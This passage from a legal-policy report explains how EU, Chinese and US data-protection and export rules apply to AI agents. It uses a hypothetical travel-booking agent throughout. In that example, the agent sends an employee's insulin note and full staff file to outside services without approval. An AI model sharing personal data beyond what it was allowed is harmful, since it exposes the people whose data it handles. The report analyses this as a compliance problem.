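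A recruitment agent already has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which the postponement does not affect. In October 2026 the member states backed a separate amendment to the GDPR that would treat training AI models on personal data as a legitimate interest, a legal basis that does not require consent. *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026), from the Dutch news site Security.NL, quotes noyb's objection that this would put the commercial interests of AI companies above fundamental rights. The member states still have to negotiate the text with the European Parliament and the Commission.

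### Non-personal data and health records

Agents also handle data that identifies nobody, such as machine readings or a company's total travel budget. The GDPR does not restrict the transfer of this data. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to protect such data in the EU from access by foreign governments where that access would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement covers a foreign order, the provider may comply only if, among other conditions, the foreign legal system requires such orders to give reasons and be proportionate, and a court there can review the provider's objection. The provider may hand over only the minimum data and must normally tell its customer first.

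The duty in Article 32 falls on the cloud provider and does not forbid the company to send its own travel budget abroad. It covers only data held in the EU, so it does not protect the copy that the agent has sent to Virginia. The Act does not mention hosted language models, but its broad definition of a data processing service probably covers many of them.

EU law does not require all health data to stay in the EU. The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 lets member states require health care providers to store patient records in the EU. The bodies that give researchers access to health data will have to store and process it in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision. The main parts of the regulation apply only from March 2029.

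A hospital subject to a national storage rule would have to check whether its agent's memory or the model provider's logs store copies of records abroad. The storage rules would not cover the diabetes note in the Madrid staff file, because the employer is not a health care provider, but Article 9 of the GDPR still protects the note.

### Regulators on security and transparency

The AEPD was the first European data protection authority to publish such detailed guidance on agents, according to the IAPP (2026). Its guide includes a minimum security test called the Rule of 2, which engineers first devised for web browsers. An agent should not combine all three of these properties:

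- it processes content from sources that nobody controls;
- it can access sensitive information;
- it acts without human supervision.

An agent that answers email on its own can have all three properties, because anyone may write to it, and the AEPD says companies should not allow this. The booking agent also has all three, since it reads hotel offers written by outsiders, opens staff files and books rooms without approval. The company could ask the employee to confirm each booking, which would remove the third property for that action, but the agent would also need supervision when it sends emails or writes to memory. The AEPD presents the rule as a starting point, since an agent can meet it and still collect too much data.

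The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also focused on security. On 12 February 2026 it warned of major risks in agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can operate a user's apps and files. The Dutch government cited the warning in an answer to parliament published by the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026). The government added that far-reaching autonomy and agents' ability to interact with other software may create systemic risks, which the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to address.

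Ireland's Data Protection Commission has particular influence because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes how it advises companies before they launch AI products, a voluntary process separate from formal inquiries. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the commission reviewed around 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Transparency problems came up in 72% of its supervisory decisions, and the commission expects more cases about agents.

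Some companies had withheld information about their processing for reasons they thought legitimate, such as not helping fraudsters evade detection. The commission replied that explaining the processing afterwards does not satisfy the duty to inform people beforehand. An agent's log therefore can't make up for a privacy notice that left out an expected recipient of the data.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) followed on 4 December. It says that training AI models on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. Companies may train on health data and other specially protected data only in full compliance with the law, and several have promised not to train on such data at all. The statement deals with training and does not settle when an agent may read a stranger's message to carry out its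 owner's request. The commission is still examining other problems with agents.

The United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may make significant automated decisions on most legal grounds if it informs people and lets them contest the result and obtain human review. Decisions based on health data remain more restricted. The Information Commissioner's Office closed its call for evidence on agents on 20 November 2026 and has yet to issue its statutory code.

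### Do the existing rules fit agents?

If an agent is only a means of processing, as Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) holds, then a company's existing duties cover its use, because the company can't shed them by changing tools. The opposing argument is that a company has to arrange processor contracts and transfer assessments before it sends data, and it can't do so for a service that the agent picks during a run. A human assistant who comes across an unfamiliar service can ask the legal department first, but an agent may use the service within seconds, and do the same for hundreds of employees.

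Nannini and colleagues describe a related difficulty with the AI Act. Earlier scholars had found that the Act assumes distinct products, stable risks and fixed roles, while agents adapt, delegate tasks and act through chains of tools. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

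This advice is close to the AEPD's, which includes a catalogue of services and a list of those the agent may use. Both depend on someone choosing the services in advance, so the disagreement matters most for agents that may use any service they find on the web. The argument about timing seems right for these agents, because the company cannot show that it had the necessary contract or transfer mechanism for every recipient. That makes it unlawful for such an agent to share personal data freely, but it does not reveal a gap in the law. The company can still let the agent search the open web if its queries identify nobody, as with the hotel search.

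## What does Chinese law require of agents that handle data?

The booking run takes the Shanghai employee's file from China to Frankfurt and then to Virginia. EU law mostly leaves the company to assess whether a transfer is safe. In China, the company's duties depend on how many people's information it exports, how sensitive that information is and whether it affects national security. The largest and most sensitive exports need government approval in advance.

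### Three laws and a duty to store data in China

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, regulates computer networks and the organisations that run them. The Data Security Law of 2021 covers data of every kind. According to Linklaters' *Data Protected PRC*, it concentrates on data relevant to national security, the economy and the public interest, most of which is not about individuals. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) covers personal information. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs a single system for data exports under all three laws. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval.

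The PIPL's duty to store personal data in mainland China applies to operators of critical information infrastructure and to any handler (roughly, a controller) with more personal data than a threshold set by the Cyberspace Administration. Infrastructure operators run systems in fields such as energy, transport and finance whose failure could seriously harm the country, and the authority for each field notifies them of their status. The Cybersecurity Law also requires them to keep important data in mainland China. Most employers fall into neither group and may keep staff records abroad if they export them lawfully. Even an infrastructure operator may send a copy abroad after passing a government security assessment.

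### Important data

"Important data" is a legal category with its own export rules. China's 2024 regulations on network data define it as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. The regulator cited these regulations in answers translated in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*.

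Hotel bookings for three colleagues are not important data, but an agent can export important data in a prompt that contains no personal information. The Beijing Municipal Government has published a list of important data for the car industry that includes serious undisclosed security flaws in vehicles. If a carmaker's coding agent described such a flaw to a model hosted abroad, the company would need a security assessment. A filter that looked only for personal information would let the prompt through.

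Companies must identify and report important data under the rules for their field. They don't need to apply for an assessment of data unless an authority has notified them that it is important or publicly designated it as such. Once notified, a company that wants to export the data has two months to apply, with no extension. Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025) advises the company to stop exporting the data until the assessment is complete. Since 20 August 2026, handlers of important data have also had to assess their security risks every year, according to GMT8 Press (2026).

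By March 2025 the regulator had completed 298 assessments. It had rejected 7 of the 44 that involved important data, and had cleared 325 of the 509 items of important data that companies wanted to export.

### The export routes and their thresholds

A company that exports personal information may need a security assessment, a standard contract or a certification. The current thresholds are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024). The count of people whose information the company has exported restarts each year on 1 January.

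| What the company exports | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Any personal information, if the company operates critical infrastructure | Security assessment |
| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
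| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

The company applies for a security assessment to the national Cyberspace Administration through its provincial office. Officials examine whether the export is necessary, and whether it needs to cover so many people and include every item of information. An approval lasts three years. The company can extend it for another three if, among other conditions, the purpose and the recipient stay the same and the expected volume grows by no more than 20%.

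The government writes the standard contract, which the company signs with the recipient abroad. Unlike the EU's standard clauses, it must be filed with the provincial regulator, together with an assessment of the effects on the people concerned. Certification has been available under new rules since 1 January 2026 (China Daily, *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer*, 2025). An approved body inspects the company's data handling and monitors it afterwards. A certified multinational group can move data among its own companies without a separate contract for each one, which would suit the Shanghai subsidiary and its German parent.

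The standard contract is awkward for an agent that picks its own services. In October 2025, the regulator said that the contract's appendix must name any other party abroad to which the foreign recipient will pass the information (Zhou 2025, *China’s Cross-Border Data Transfer*). The German parent would have to list the model provider in Virginia and the booking service in Singapore, but the list would not include a service that the agent found during a run. A change in the purpose, the kind of information or the place of storage requires a new impact assessment, an amended contract and another filing. Moving the inference endpoint to a different country could therefore require all three.

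### Exports that need no route

Some exports of personal information are exempt even above the thresholds:

- those necessary for a contract to which the person is a party, such as an air ticket or hotel booking;
- those necessary to manage staff across borders under lawful employment rules or a collective contract;
- those necessary in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property;
- information collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again, if the company has added no Chinese personal information or important data.

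Free trade zones can also publish lists of data that need an export route, and a company in the zone may export any other data without one. By early 2025, these lists covered 17 fields.

The regulator reads the hotel exemption narrowly. It does not cover a person in China who books a hotel in China, because that contract does not require her information to leave the country. If the Shanghai employee travels to Beijing and the agent arranges the trip from Frankfurt, the company needs another exemption or one of the routes.

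The hotel in Singapore clearly needs the employee's name. Comparing room prices does not require sending her passport number to the model in Virginia, and the company could use a model hosted in China instead. It is unclear whether the employee is a party to the contract if her employer books and pays.

The staff exemption may fit better. In *在华外企向境外提供 HR 数据的合规问题*, a guide for foreign companies in China, Huang and Guo list business travel among the reasons employers export staff data. They advise companies to check which of these purposes really belong to cross-border staff management. The regulator has not made a general ruling on whether passport and bank details qualify. The employer has to show that each is necessary, so an agent that fetches the whole staff file because one field might be useful would probably exceed the exemption.

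### An example with 40,000 employees

Suppose a manufacturer has 40,000 employees in mainland China, and its agent sends their travel records to the parent company in Germany. Each record contains the employee's name, work email address, preferred airline and next destination city. The manufacturer does not operate critical infrastructure and exports no other personal information that year.

If none of this data is sensitive, the company is below the threshold of 100,000 people, so it needs none of the three routes and does not have to rely on the staff exemption.

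If every record includes a health note, the company needs a security assessment, because health information is sensitive under the PIPL and 40,000 people is above the threshold of 10,000. If only 600 employees have a note, only those 600 count toward that threshold, and a standard contract or certification is enough.

The staff exemption could remove even that requirement, because it does not exclude sensitive information. But the company would have to show that the parent company needs the notes, and that need is doubtful for hotel bookings. Software in China could delete the notes before the export, and the company would then have no sensitive data to count.

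Even without health notes, the 40,000 records might count as sensitive. The PIPL also treats a person's whereabouts as sensitive, and a detailed history of where an employee stayed and when might qualify. The records would then need an assessment unless the staff exemption applied. The company should settle this before it configures the agent.

The thresholds are also difficult for software that checks one tool call at a time, because they apply to the whole company. Under the Beijing list, each person counts once, however often her data crosses the border. The software therefore needs a record of everyone whose information any department has exported since January. The call that adds the 10,000th person with a health note can look the same as the one before it, but it brings the company under the assessment rule.

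### Consent and necessity

A company that is exempt from using a route still has to notify people and carry out an impact assessment. According to the regulator's Q&A of 24 July 2026, summarised in Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026), the notice must give the foreign recipient's identity, the purpose, the kinds of information and how people can exercise their rights. For sensitive information, it must also explain why the export is necessary and how it could affect the person.

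If the company relies on consent, it needs separate consent to the export. It cannot bundle this consent with other permissions or rely on a blanket authorisation. A signed document, a pop-up confirmation or an email reply is enough. If the company has another legal ground under the PIPL, such as needing the data for a contract or to manage staff under lawful employment rules, it does not need consent but must still give the notice.

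An agent could show the pop-up itself when it finds a new service, which would work for someone booking her own trip. In the booking run, however, the Madrid employee is using the agent, and she cannot consent for her colleague in Shanghai. The agent would have to pause and ask the colleague for consent, or the company would have to rely on a legal ground other than consent and have told the colleague beforehand who would receive her data.

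The same Q&A uses recruitment to illustrate necessity. A Chinese subsidiary may send applicants' CVs to headquarters only if headquarters takes part in the hiring decision, and may then send only the information the decision requires. Applicants are not yet employees, so the staff exemption does not cover them. A recruitment agent with one shared database for the whole group would break the necessity rule whenever it copied a Chinese applicant's CV to an office not involved in the hiring decision.

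JD Supra's *China Monthly Data Protection Update* (2025) describes the first published penalty for failing to use an export route. The company had sent Chinese users' information to its headquarters in France without an assessment, a standard contract or a certification. It had also failed to inform users properly, obtain separate consent or encrypt the data.

### Relief for small handlers

On 22 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued simpler rules for small handlers, according to Reed Smith's *China simplifies compliance for small-scale personal information handlers* (2026). The rules took effect on 1 September and apply to organisations that process the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people. The manufacturer with 40,000 employees would qualify only if its employees, customers and other contacts totalled fewer than 100,000.

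The rules change little for small companies that export data, although China Briefing's *China Simplified Data Compliance for Small Companies* (2026) presents them as an exemption from the usual export routes. The conditions largely repeat the exemptions that every company already had and add one for exports necessary to perform a legal duty. A small company that exports health notes without fitting one of the exemptions still needs a standard contract or certification.

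Small handlers get more relief on paperwork and penalties. They can use a checklist for impact assessments and need a compliance audit only once every five years. Regulators will waive the penalty if their violation is minor, harmless and promptly corrected. For other companies, a serious violation of the PIPL can cost up to 50 million yuan (about $7.4 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

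### Credit data as a sector regime

Some fields have lists that apply the general rules to specific types of data. China's commerce ministry published one for personal credit reporting (MOFCOM, 2025). For credit checks, loan applications and monitoring existing loans, it classifies identity document numbers, credit scores and loan amounts as sensitive. A company that exports such data on 10,000 people or more needs a security assessment. Names, occupations and records of late payment are classified as ordinary personal information, for which the threshold is 1 million people.

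Software can apply a list like this more easily than the general law, because the list names the data fields and the business purpose. A bank's agent could look up "credit score" in the list without having to interpret the word "sensitive". The same field may be classified differently elsewhere, so the rule for credit agencies doesn't determine whether passport numbers in a travel file are sensitive.

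### The 2026 policy on agents

The rules described so far apply to any software. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry published a policy specifically on agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes a full translation.

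The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions that it may make autonomously. Users keep the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them. The Opinions do not assign particular actions to these classes. A company might let its booking agent compare hotels autonomously, require authorisation for the booking, and let only the employee decide whether to disclose an illness. But the classes define the user's authority over the agent, and the user may not be the person whose information it handles. If a colleague in Madrid gives the agent its instructions, the Shanghai employee has to rely on the PIPL for protection.

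The policy also calls for "embedded rules and behavioral guardrails" to keep agents within the law and, for important uses, for developers to explore blockchain and similar technology so that others can verify and trace what an agent did. It does not specify what a guardrail must block or what a record must contain.

In sensitive sectors, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's own regulator are to decide where agents may operate, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. Agents for everyday office work and entertainment face lighter supervision, through self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. An ordinary booking agent would probably be in this second group, but an agent that approves loans would not.

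The Opinions appear from their text to be policy rather than binding law for companies. They mostly direct public bodies to research, improve or encourage something, and they tie filing and recalls to existing laws and standards. They have no commencement date or penalty clause, whereas the 2024 export Provisions state when they take effect and provide for legal liability if a company refuses to correct serious problems. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the central government's website, describes the Opinions as guidelines. The Opinions did not become enforceable on 15 July 2026, when separate rules on human-like AI services took effect.

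China's earlier rules on algorithms and generative AI can still impose binding filing duties. Reed Smith advises that regulators will probably treat an agent offered to customers or suppliers as a service to the public. The company would then have to file both the algorithm and the generative AI service, which in practice only companies with a presence in China can do. These duties mostly don't apply to an agent that only the company's own staff use.

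### Standards and the industry pact

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gave more practical instructions. On 1 July 2026, after a consultation in the spring, it issued security guidelines for deploying and using agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), an organisation should assess an agent's security before using it, harden the system before deployment, strictly control the agent's permissions, and securely erase its data when retiring it. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guidelines as a way to help users comply with the data laws. They are a practice guide, so a regulator would still base a fine on one of those laws.

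Hong Kong has its own privacy law, but its regulator, the PCPD (2026), drew on the mainland guidelines for a checklist. In it, the PCPD advises users to switch on logging, refuse the agent administrator rights, define high-risk operations in advance and regularly review the agent's long-term memory. The accompanying guidance lists sending personal data to third parties among the actions that may need a person's approval. By that standard, the booking agent should not have sent the words about insulin to Singapore without approval.

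China is also giving agents identities. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a national standard for connecting agents, which the market regulator released on 26 June 2026. The standard's seven parts include identity codes and a common system for managing them. An identity code can help establish which agent made a call, but not whether the company behind that agent is allowed to receive the data. The Opinions propose a registration platform with information about developers, deployment methods and compliance certificates. If the platform also listed each operator's location, it could provide facts about recipients that tool descriptions usually lack.

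Some of this may become compulsory. TC260 consulted from 29 July to 12 August on draft security requirements for how agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* links that draft to an approved project for a mandatory national standard.

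In July the Internet Society of China, an industry body, released a self-regulatory pact on how agents collect, process and use personal information. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other companies were the first to sign. The pact gives people no new right to sue if their data leaks.

She may have a claim under the PIPL, which makes a handler liable for the harm its processing causes unless it can prove that it was not at fault. An employer that has kept no record of its agent's tool calls will find this hard to prove. Dividing the loss is harder still because, as Reed Smith points out, the developer, the model provider, the employer and an individual employee may all have contributed, and existing law does not clearly allocate responsibility among them. Reed Smith recommends that companies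 allocate it in their contracts.

### Development first, or state control?

Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The Opinions name 19 uses that the government wants to promote. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites a national target of more than 70% adoption for agents and similar products by 2027. The 2024 exemptions and the relief for small handlers also suggest that the government wants ordinary business data to move.

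The policy can be read as state control because the government decides what counts as important data and can refuse to let it leave the country. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) notes that the Opinions appeared just over two weeks after the authorities blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The Opinions also promote compatibility with open-source chips and operating systems, which Geopolitechs connects to China's wish not to depend on foreign technology.

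Each reading fits a different part of the system. An employer with a few thousand staff can export ordinary travel data without government permission if it gives notice, has a legal ground and assesses the impact. A carmaker with important data needs permission, and figures up to March 2025 show that it may not get it. The state-control reading is more persuasive for the carmaker, whose agent might have to run entirely in China while an application is pending.

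## What do US state and federal rules require of agents that handle data?

No general American rule restricts sending personal data abroad, so the company needs neither a transfer mechanism nor government approval when the booking agent copies the Los Angeles employee's file to Frankfurt. Federal and state laws limit foreign storage or access only for certain kinds of data, such as patient records and genomes, and for certain countries. Otherwise the company's duties come mainly from state privacy laws. The law firm Wiley counted 21 comprehensive ones in *SECURE Data Act* (2026), an April alert about a federal bill that would replace them.

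### How state privacy laws differ from the GDPR

Most state laws let a company use personal data for the purposes it has disclosed until the person objects, whereas the GDPR requires a legal basis before any use. Residents can typically opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that feeds into important decisions. They can also ask to see, correct or delete their data. Most states require consent before a company uses sensitive data, such as health information, while California gives people a right to limit its use. Maryland is stricter than either, letting a company collect sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary for something the person asked for, and banning its sale.

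Nearly all of these laws exclude people acting as employees, but California's covers them. If the company opened an office in Austin, Texas's general privacy act would not apply to its employees' travel files.

In California, a "sale" includes disclosing personal information to a third party for any valuable consideration, so an agent's tool call can be a sale even if no money changes hands. A service provider that works for a company under a contract with the required terms is not a third party, so the company should have such a contract with its model provider. The provider may then use the data to improve its own service, but not to perform services for someone else. It is unclear which of these training a general model would count as.

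### California's purpose test and risk assessments

California's rules are closer to the GDPR than their opt-out model suggests. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a company's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose the person would reasonably expect. Her expectations depend partly on whether she can tell that other companies are involved. An online shopper expects a delivery firm to get her address. The Los Angeles employee would expect a hotel to get her name, but perhaps not a model provider in Virginia to get her whole staff file. The company should tell her about the provider and send it less of her data.

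The regulations also require that corrected information stays corrected. In one of their examples, a business that fixes an error must then stop a data broker's next update from restoring it. An agent with a memory may restore an error by itself if it reads an old email containing the error after the company has corrected an employee's record.

Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) lists six kinds of processing that require a risk assessment, including selling data, using automated technology for significant decisions, and processing sensitive information. California treats passport numbers and the contents of emails not meant for the business as sensitive. The booking agent therefore needs an assessment, and so would an agent that reads employees' private mail. An exception for staff data covers purposes such as payroll and benefits but does not mention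 travel.

The assessment must state the specific purpose, the minimum information needed for it, the likely harms and the safeguards. A company must complete it before starting a new activity, but has until the end of 2027 for activities already under way when the rules took effect in January 2026. The first summaries are due by 1 April 2028 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). After a material change, the company has 45 days to update the assessment. An agent could cause such a change without anyone noticing if it starts using a new service.

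### Automated decisions from January 2027

Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decision-making technology from 1 January 2027. The term covers technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business that uses it to make a "significant decision" must notify people beforehand, explain on request how it reached the result, and generally let people opt out. The business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. The opt-out requirement also has exceptions for some hiring and work-allocation tools.

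Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment opportunities or health care. During the rulemaking, a commenter objected that the definition could cover agentic AI systems that automate routine business functions. The California Privacy Protection Agency answered in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, that the duties apply to the extent that a business uses such tools to make a significant decision. An agent that only does routine work therefore does not fall under the rules just because it is autonomous.

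Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* lists seven types of employment decision: hiring, allocation of work, compensation, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. The agent makes none of these decisions when it chooses a hotel for the Los Angeles employee, but it might be allocating work if it chose which employees should go to Singapore.

The definition of housing includes any "sleeping place" for temporary occupancy, which on its face could mean a hotel room. A hotel chain's agent that turned guests away because of their profiles might therefore be making significant decisions. Refusing someone only because the hotel is full or their payment failed does not count as a significant decision.

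A business can avoid these duties by having a person make the decision. That person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. Several commenters thought this requirement too weak, arguing that people rely too much on automated systems and that companies had used nominal human involvement to escape New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Business groups complained that reviewing all relevant information could be impossible. The agency replied that reviewers do not have to examine everything, but do need enough time to analyse the output.

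As written, the test would catch a manager who approves an agent's list without reading it, but this could be hard to prove. A company would benefit from logging what its reviewers opened and how often they changed the result, because an "approve" click alone is poor evidence of analysis.

### How a browser signal carries a legal choice

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a signal by which a browser tells websites that its user opts out of the sale and sharing of her data. "Sharing" here means disclosure for advertising based on her activity across different businesses. Technologists developed the signal in 2020, and it is one of the few working cases of a legal choice that software can send and other software can carry out. The regulations and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) describe a process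 that runs roughly as follows:

1. The user turns on the setting in her browser or installs an extension that provides it.
2. With each request for a page, the browser sends a header field, a line of technical information, called Sec-GPC with the value 1. It also sets a property that scripts on the page can read.
3. The business's software reads the value. A signal is legally valid if businesses commonly use its format and its sender has made clear that it means opting out of sale and sharing. GPC meets both conditions.
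4. The business applies the choice to that browser and to any profile linked to it, even one under a pseudonym. If the user is logged in, the choice also covers her account and any offline sale of her data.
5. The business stops selling and sharing as soon as it feasibly can, within 15 business days at most. An advertising auction that can stop immediately has to do so. The business also tells anyone to whom it sold the data in the meantime to comply.
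6. The website shows that it has processed the signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored".

Under the regulations, an opt-out signal overrides an account setting that permits the sale of the user's data, though the business may then ask the user for consent. If the user later logs in from a device that sends no signal, the business may not treat the lack of a signal as consent.

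This works because the signal has one value and the regulator has fixed its legal effect, so the software doesn't have to determine what is necessary or compatible. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, was just as simple technically, but most websites ignored it because no law required them to comply.

California has enforced the duty to honour opt-out signals since its 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora. The retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in 2025 and Disney paid $2.75 million in 2026 in cases that included failures to honour opt-outs. By August 2026, at least 12 states required businesses to recognise opt-out signals. Louisiana will follow in January 2027 and Vermont a year later.

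The signal also does not include the user's identity or where she lives, and it does not restrict what a business itself does with her data or what it sends to its service providers. In the booking run, it would not stop any prompts from going to Virginia, as long as the model provider has a service provider's contract.

### Agents that send or receive the signal

California defines an opt-out signal as one that a "platform, technology, or mechanism" sends on the consumer's behalf, which is broad enough to include an AI agent. If the agent adds the GPC header to its web requests and the developer explains what the header means, a business should have to honour it as it would a browser's. An "authorized agent" must be a person or a business entity, so software cannot fill that role, although the company that runs it might.

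A business that receives an opt-out signal must obey it, whatever software the business uses. But the signal arrives in a header sent to the web server, so an agent in the marketing department does not receive it. If that agent later uploads a customer list to an advertising partner, the list will include people who opted out, unless the company has saved their choices and checks them before the upload.

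It is less clear who has to send the signal. From 1 January 2027, businesses that develop or maintain a browser must include a setting for sending it, under the statute published in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.136* (2026). This would cover a browser with a built-in agent. A program that calls a hotel's booking interface directly probably isn't a browser, so its developer may not have to include the signal.

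Regulators also have not said what happens when an agent clicks "accept" on a request for consent. California defines consent as an indication of the consumer's own wishes, and lists guardians and people with power of attorney among those who can give it for her. An agent that clicks only to get past a banner is hardly expressing her wishes. If a developer turns on an opt-out signal for every user by default, businesses in some states may not be bound by it. Connecticut, for example, requires the user to make an affirmative choice.

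California's privacy agency knows of concerns about how AI systems handle opt-out signals but has not taken them up. *Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS) Rulemaking Recommendations* (Kim and Grenda, 2026) lists "AI handling of GPC" (Global Privacy Control) among the themes of 43 public comments. One of these, Box Commons' *Preliminary Comment on CPPA Opt-Out Preference Signals*, asked for verifiable standards for AI systems that process signals. The agency's staff recommended four other subjects for rulemaking, including pseudonymous profiles and the timing of tracking technologies. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the agency's board voted unanimously in August to start formal rulemaking.

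### States that restrict where health and genetic data goes

Texas has the clearest rule on where data must be kept. A 2025 statute, Senate Bill 1188, requires health care organisations and others that hold patient information to keep electronic health records physically in the United States or its territories. The rule has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers records held by cloud companies. Only people who need a record for their work may access it. Penalties range from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for a deliberate one committed for profit.

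Florida has had a similar rule since July 2023. Health care providers that use certified electronic record systems must ensure that any patient information stored offsite stays in the continental United States, its territories or Canada.

Both statutes concern physical storage, and it is unclear when using a language model counts as storage. If a hospital's agent sends a record to an inference endpoint in Dublin and the provider logs the prompt, a copy is stored in Ireland. If the endpoint deletes the text as soon as it has replied, the hospital can argue that it never stored the record there. Neither statute expressly addresses this, so a cautious hospital would use an American endpoint.

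Some states restrict where genetic data can be stored or sent. Montana forbids storing residents' genetic data in countries that the US government has sanctioned or designated as foreign adversaries, and requires the resident's consent before a company stores it anywhere else abroad. Texas restricts transfers of residents' genome data to foreign adversaries. Whether a genetic testing service's agent may call a tool can therefore depend on where the customer lives, where the server is and whether there is a record of consent.

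### Washington's consumer health law

Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most businesses since March 2024, covers health data that HIPAA (the federal health privacy law) does not protect. It applies to businesses regardless of their revenue. A business needs consent to collect health data, and separate consent to share it, unless doing so is necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested. To sell the data, the business needs a signed authorisation, which expires after a year. Unlike most state privacy laws, the act lets people sue, under the state's consumer protection law.

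Health data under the act includes conclusions about a person's health drawn from other information. Suppose a woman in Seattle asks a travel website's agent for a room with a refrigerator for her insulin. Her request gives the site health data. The site would also have health data if she asked only for the refrigerator and the agent inferred from her earlier searches that she has diabetes. As in the booking run, the hotel needs to know only about the refrigerator, so the agent would probably need her consent to mention the insulin.

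A filter that looks for medical terms in the customer's messages would miss an inference the model makes itself. The company would have to check the agent's memory and outgoing tool calls as well. After a valid deletion request, the company must also notify every service and third party that received the data, which it can do only if it has a record of the agent's calls.

The act excludes people acting in an employment context, so it would not protect the company's own staff if they worked in Seattle.

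### Federal health and finance rules

HIPAA lets a hospital use a hosted language model for patient records if the model's provider signs a business associate agreement, a contract that limits how it may use the records and requires safeguards. For many purposes, the hospital may disclose only the minimum necessary, but this limit does not apply to disclosures to health care providers for treatment. HIPAA doesn't require records to stay in the country, but a hospital in Houston must also follow Texas's stricter rule.

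The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 applies to banks, lenders and other financial institutions. They must explain their privacy practices and, with exceptions, let customers opt out before they share private financial information with unaffiliated companies. They can usually share it with a service provider without offering an opt-out, but they must select and oversee the provider. A bank whose agent sends account histories to a model provider would need a suitable contract with the provider and evidence of its security. Like HIPAA, the act contains no general duty to keep data in the United States.

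### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

The main federal limit on foreign access to data is a national security rule, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). It took effect on 8 April 2025, and duties to audit and keep compliance records followed that October. The rule restricts dealings that would give "countries of concern", or people and firms tied to them, access to Americans' data. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. A different law, the CLOUD Act, covers US authorities' own demands for data held abroad.

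The rule applies once the data exceeds one of these thresholds within 12 months:

| Kind of data | More than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other biological data of this type, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

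If one collection mixes several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. The rule still covers data that has been encrypted or had names removed. It covers certain data about government personnel and sensitive government sites in any amount.

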